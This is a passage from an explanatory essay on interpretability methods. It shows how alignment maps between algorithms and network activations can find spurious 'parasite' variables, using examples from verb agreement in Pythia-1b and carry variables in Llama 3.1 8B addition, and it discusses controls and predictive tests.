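In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. Suppose the state of a network after it processes the subject is (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The rest of the network outputs "is" if n is negative and "are" if n is positive, regardless of g. "The man" gives the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1).

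Now we re-describe the state with the coordinates

u = g, v = n − g.

This map is linear, and we can undo it with g = u and n = u + v. The base, "the man", becomes (−1, 0), and the source, "the woman", becomes (1, −2). If we copy u from the source into the base, we get (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the network outputs "are". Copying u changes the number as well as the gender, though it seems to change only the gender, because it keeps n − g fixed. When g goes up by 2, n has to go up by 2 as well.

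Someone might therefore claim that the network follows the rule "singular verbs for men, plural verbs for women". The table shows the results for all four combinations of singular subjects.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Verb under the gender rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| man | woman | (1, 1) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1, −3) | is | is |
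| woman | woman | (1, −1) | is | are |

The rule is right about both swaps that change the gender. It fails in the last row, where the swap changes nothing and the network produces "The woman is" as usual, so the network's ordinary behaviour is enough to refute it. A parasite is harder to detect when the proposed algorithm also gives the right answers.

We also couldn't have caught this mistake by looking for unnatural activations. Satchel Grant and colleagues warned in 2025 about interventions that put a network into states it doesn't reach by itself. But (1, 1) is the state that "the women" would produce, so it is normal for the network, though not for a sentence about one person.

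Rotations are less vulnerable because they can't amplify a difference. If we swap g + n and keep n − g fixed, the base moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is on the border between "is" and "are". But if the network recorded gender three times as strongly, as −3 and 3, the same swap would move the base from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the verb would be "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove general versions of both results. For a linear map to create a parasite, the two groups of inputs must be far apart along the first direction relative to the variation within each group, and the states must lie some distance from the point where the output changes. The map can then amplify the difference between the groups enough to change the output, without the variation within a group changing it too. For a rotation, the groups must be further apart than the states typically need to move along the second direction.

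They tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b, which is good at matching verbs to their subjects in number and pronouns to their subjects in gender. Their maps rotated all the activations and then applied a further linear map to only two of the new coordinates, one of which they swapped. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, these maps made the subject's gender strongly affect the verb's number in new sentences, and did so more consistently than rotations. The flexible maps also had the stronger effect in Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations did about as well. This suggests that rotations can find parasites in practice too, though the researchers leave the question open.

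Their definition depends on the two directions being independent, which is hard to establish in a large network. They suggest that two directions are independent if the features are unrelated in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect where the other changes the output, though neither condition is necessary. The first condition is easy to apply to gender and verb number, but it is less helpful when an algorithm connects two features that are related.

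### A carry that the model may not use

To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write down 1, and carry 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that language models may have a variable for the carry. If a model does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these additions right, but researchers couldn't find the carry variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues found it with their slightly more flexible maps. This could mean that the model had a carry variable all along and rotations were too weak to find it.

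They tested this by searching for the same kind of map, but with a carry that changed the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9 instead of by 10. The maps achieved this at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible method of addition treats a carry as 7, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses a carry. This control is better here than an untrained network because it uses the same trained model and changes only the algorithm.

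The arrangement of the activations also looked suspicious. For ordinary agreement in Pythia-1b, the activations for sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions where the model chooses singular and plural verbs. But in Llama, the activations for additions with and without a carry lay on opposite sides of a region where the answer didn't change. They had to move in a perpendicular direction before the answer went up or down by ten.

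They also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and tested the model on the same additions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed a random two-dimensional subspace instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% over ten attempts, with a variation of 0.13 points. So the subspace is enough to control the answer, but the model's accuracy barely depends on it, as with the first comparison in the circuit that never compares the faces.

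A small drop in accuracy after removing the subspace is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on it, but not proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. A large drop doesn't prove that the removed part carries the relevant information either, as Yavuz's experiment with capital cities showed. The experiments on Llama undermine one piece of evidence for the carry variable, but even if Llama doesn't use this subspace, it may represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

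### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues want a good explanation to help predict what a system will do in new cases, and they suggest that simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions. This gives us a reason to discount the map we built for the rival formula. If we add a seventeenth input, the map has no entries for it, and we have to work out the new swaps ourselves.

The Pythia experiment supports their proposal. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training examples, its accuracy was low. If the map had found a general variable for the order of the names, it should have worked equally well with any names. Tests that used only new sentences with familiar names had not revealed this problem.

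Testing on new words isn't always enough, though, because a spurious variable can generalise to words that the map has never seen, as Sutter and colleagues found. *Parasite Features* supports this with an experiment on sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", which the adjectives make positive whether the topic is food or entertainment. The researchers trained a map to let the topic determine the model's verdict anyway. They used nouns such as "meal" and "movie" for training, then tested the map with nouns such as "breakfast" and "concert" and with new adjectives. On the test sentences, swapping the topic still made the intended verdict 37 times more likely relative to the other one.

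We therefore need predictions that the map couldn't have been trained to satisfy. The simplest predictions are about how the network behaves when we don't intervene on it, such as how it answers A, B, A, C when C is new to it. Testing them doesn't involve an alignment map, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a circuit compares the faces.

The network's mistakes provide another test. If Llama uses the carry variable the map found, that variable should have the wrong value for at least some answers that are off by ten. If the variable is a parasite, it may record the carry correctly even when the answer is wrong. We could check this by reading the activations on additions the model gets wrong. The model is 99.1% accurate, so it makes only about nine errors per thousand additions, and we would need a large sample.

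We could also train the network further, as Davies imagined a speaker revising her understanding of a word. Suppose we trained Llama on a few additions in which a carry adds 20 to the answer. If all its additions depend on one carry state, the change should tend to spread to additions outside the training examples. But the training might itself create a shared state, so the test would be more convincing if we used the original map, without retraining it, to predict which answers would change.

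### What the analyst still chooses

Even with all these tests, the analyst still chooses which algorithm to look for, which layer to examine and how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The analyst also chooses the inputs, the kind of map and the accuracy that counts as a match. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case. If we have reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly, we can use only linear maps. Otherwise, we have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

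Some results depend on the network as well as on these choices. We can check this by keeping the kind of map fixed and changing the network, as with the temperature scales. With the eight-layer maps, the names algorithm matched Pythia before Pythia had learned anything, so the match wasn't a discovery about the trained model. The match with linear maps was poor early in training and good at the end, so it depended on something that had changed in the model.

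We can also keep the network fixed and change the algorithm. The flexible maps fit an algorithm whose carry adds 7 to the answer as easily as one whose carry adds 10, so the match with ordinary addition depended on which algorithm the researchers chose to test. A successful search is better evidence if the same kind of map fails on algorithms that we have good reason to reject. Choosing those algorithms also takes judgment, because we have to know something about the task to recognise an absurd one. That is easy for addition and English grammar, but much harder for a task that nobody knows how to solve step by step.
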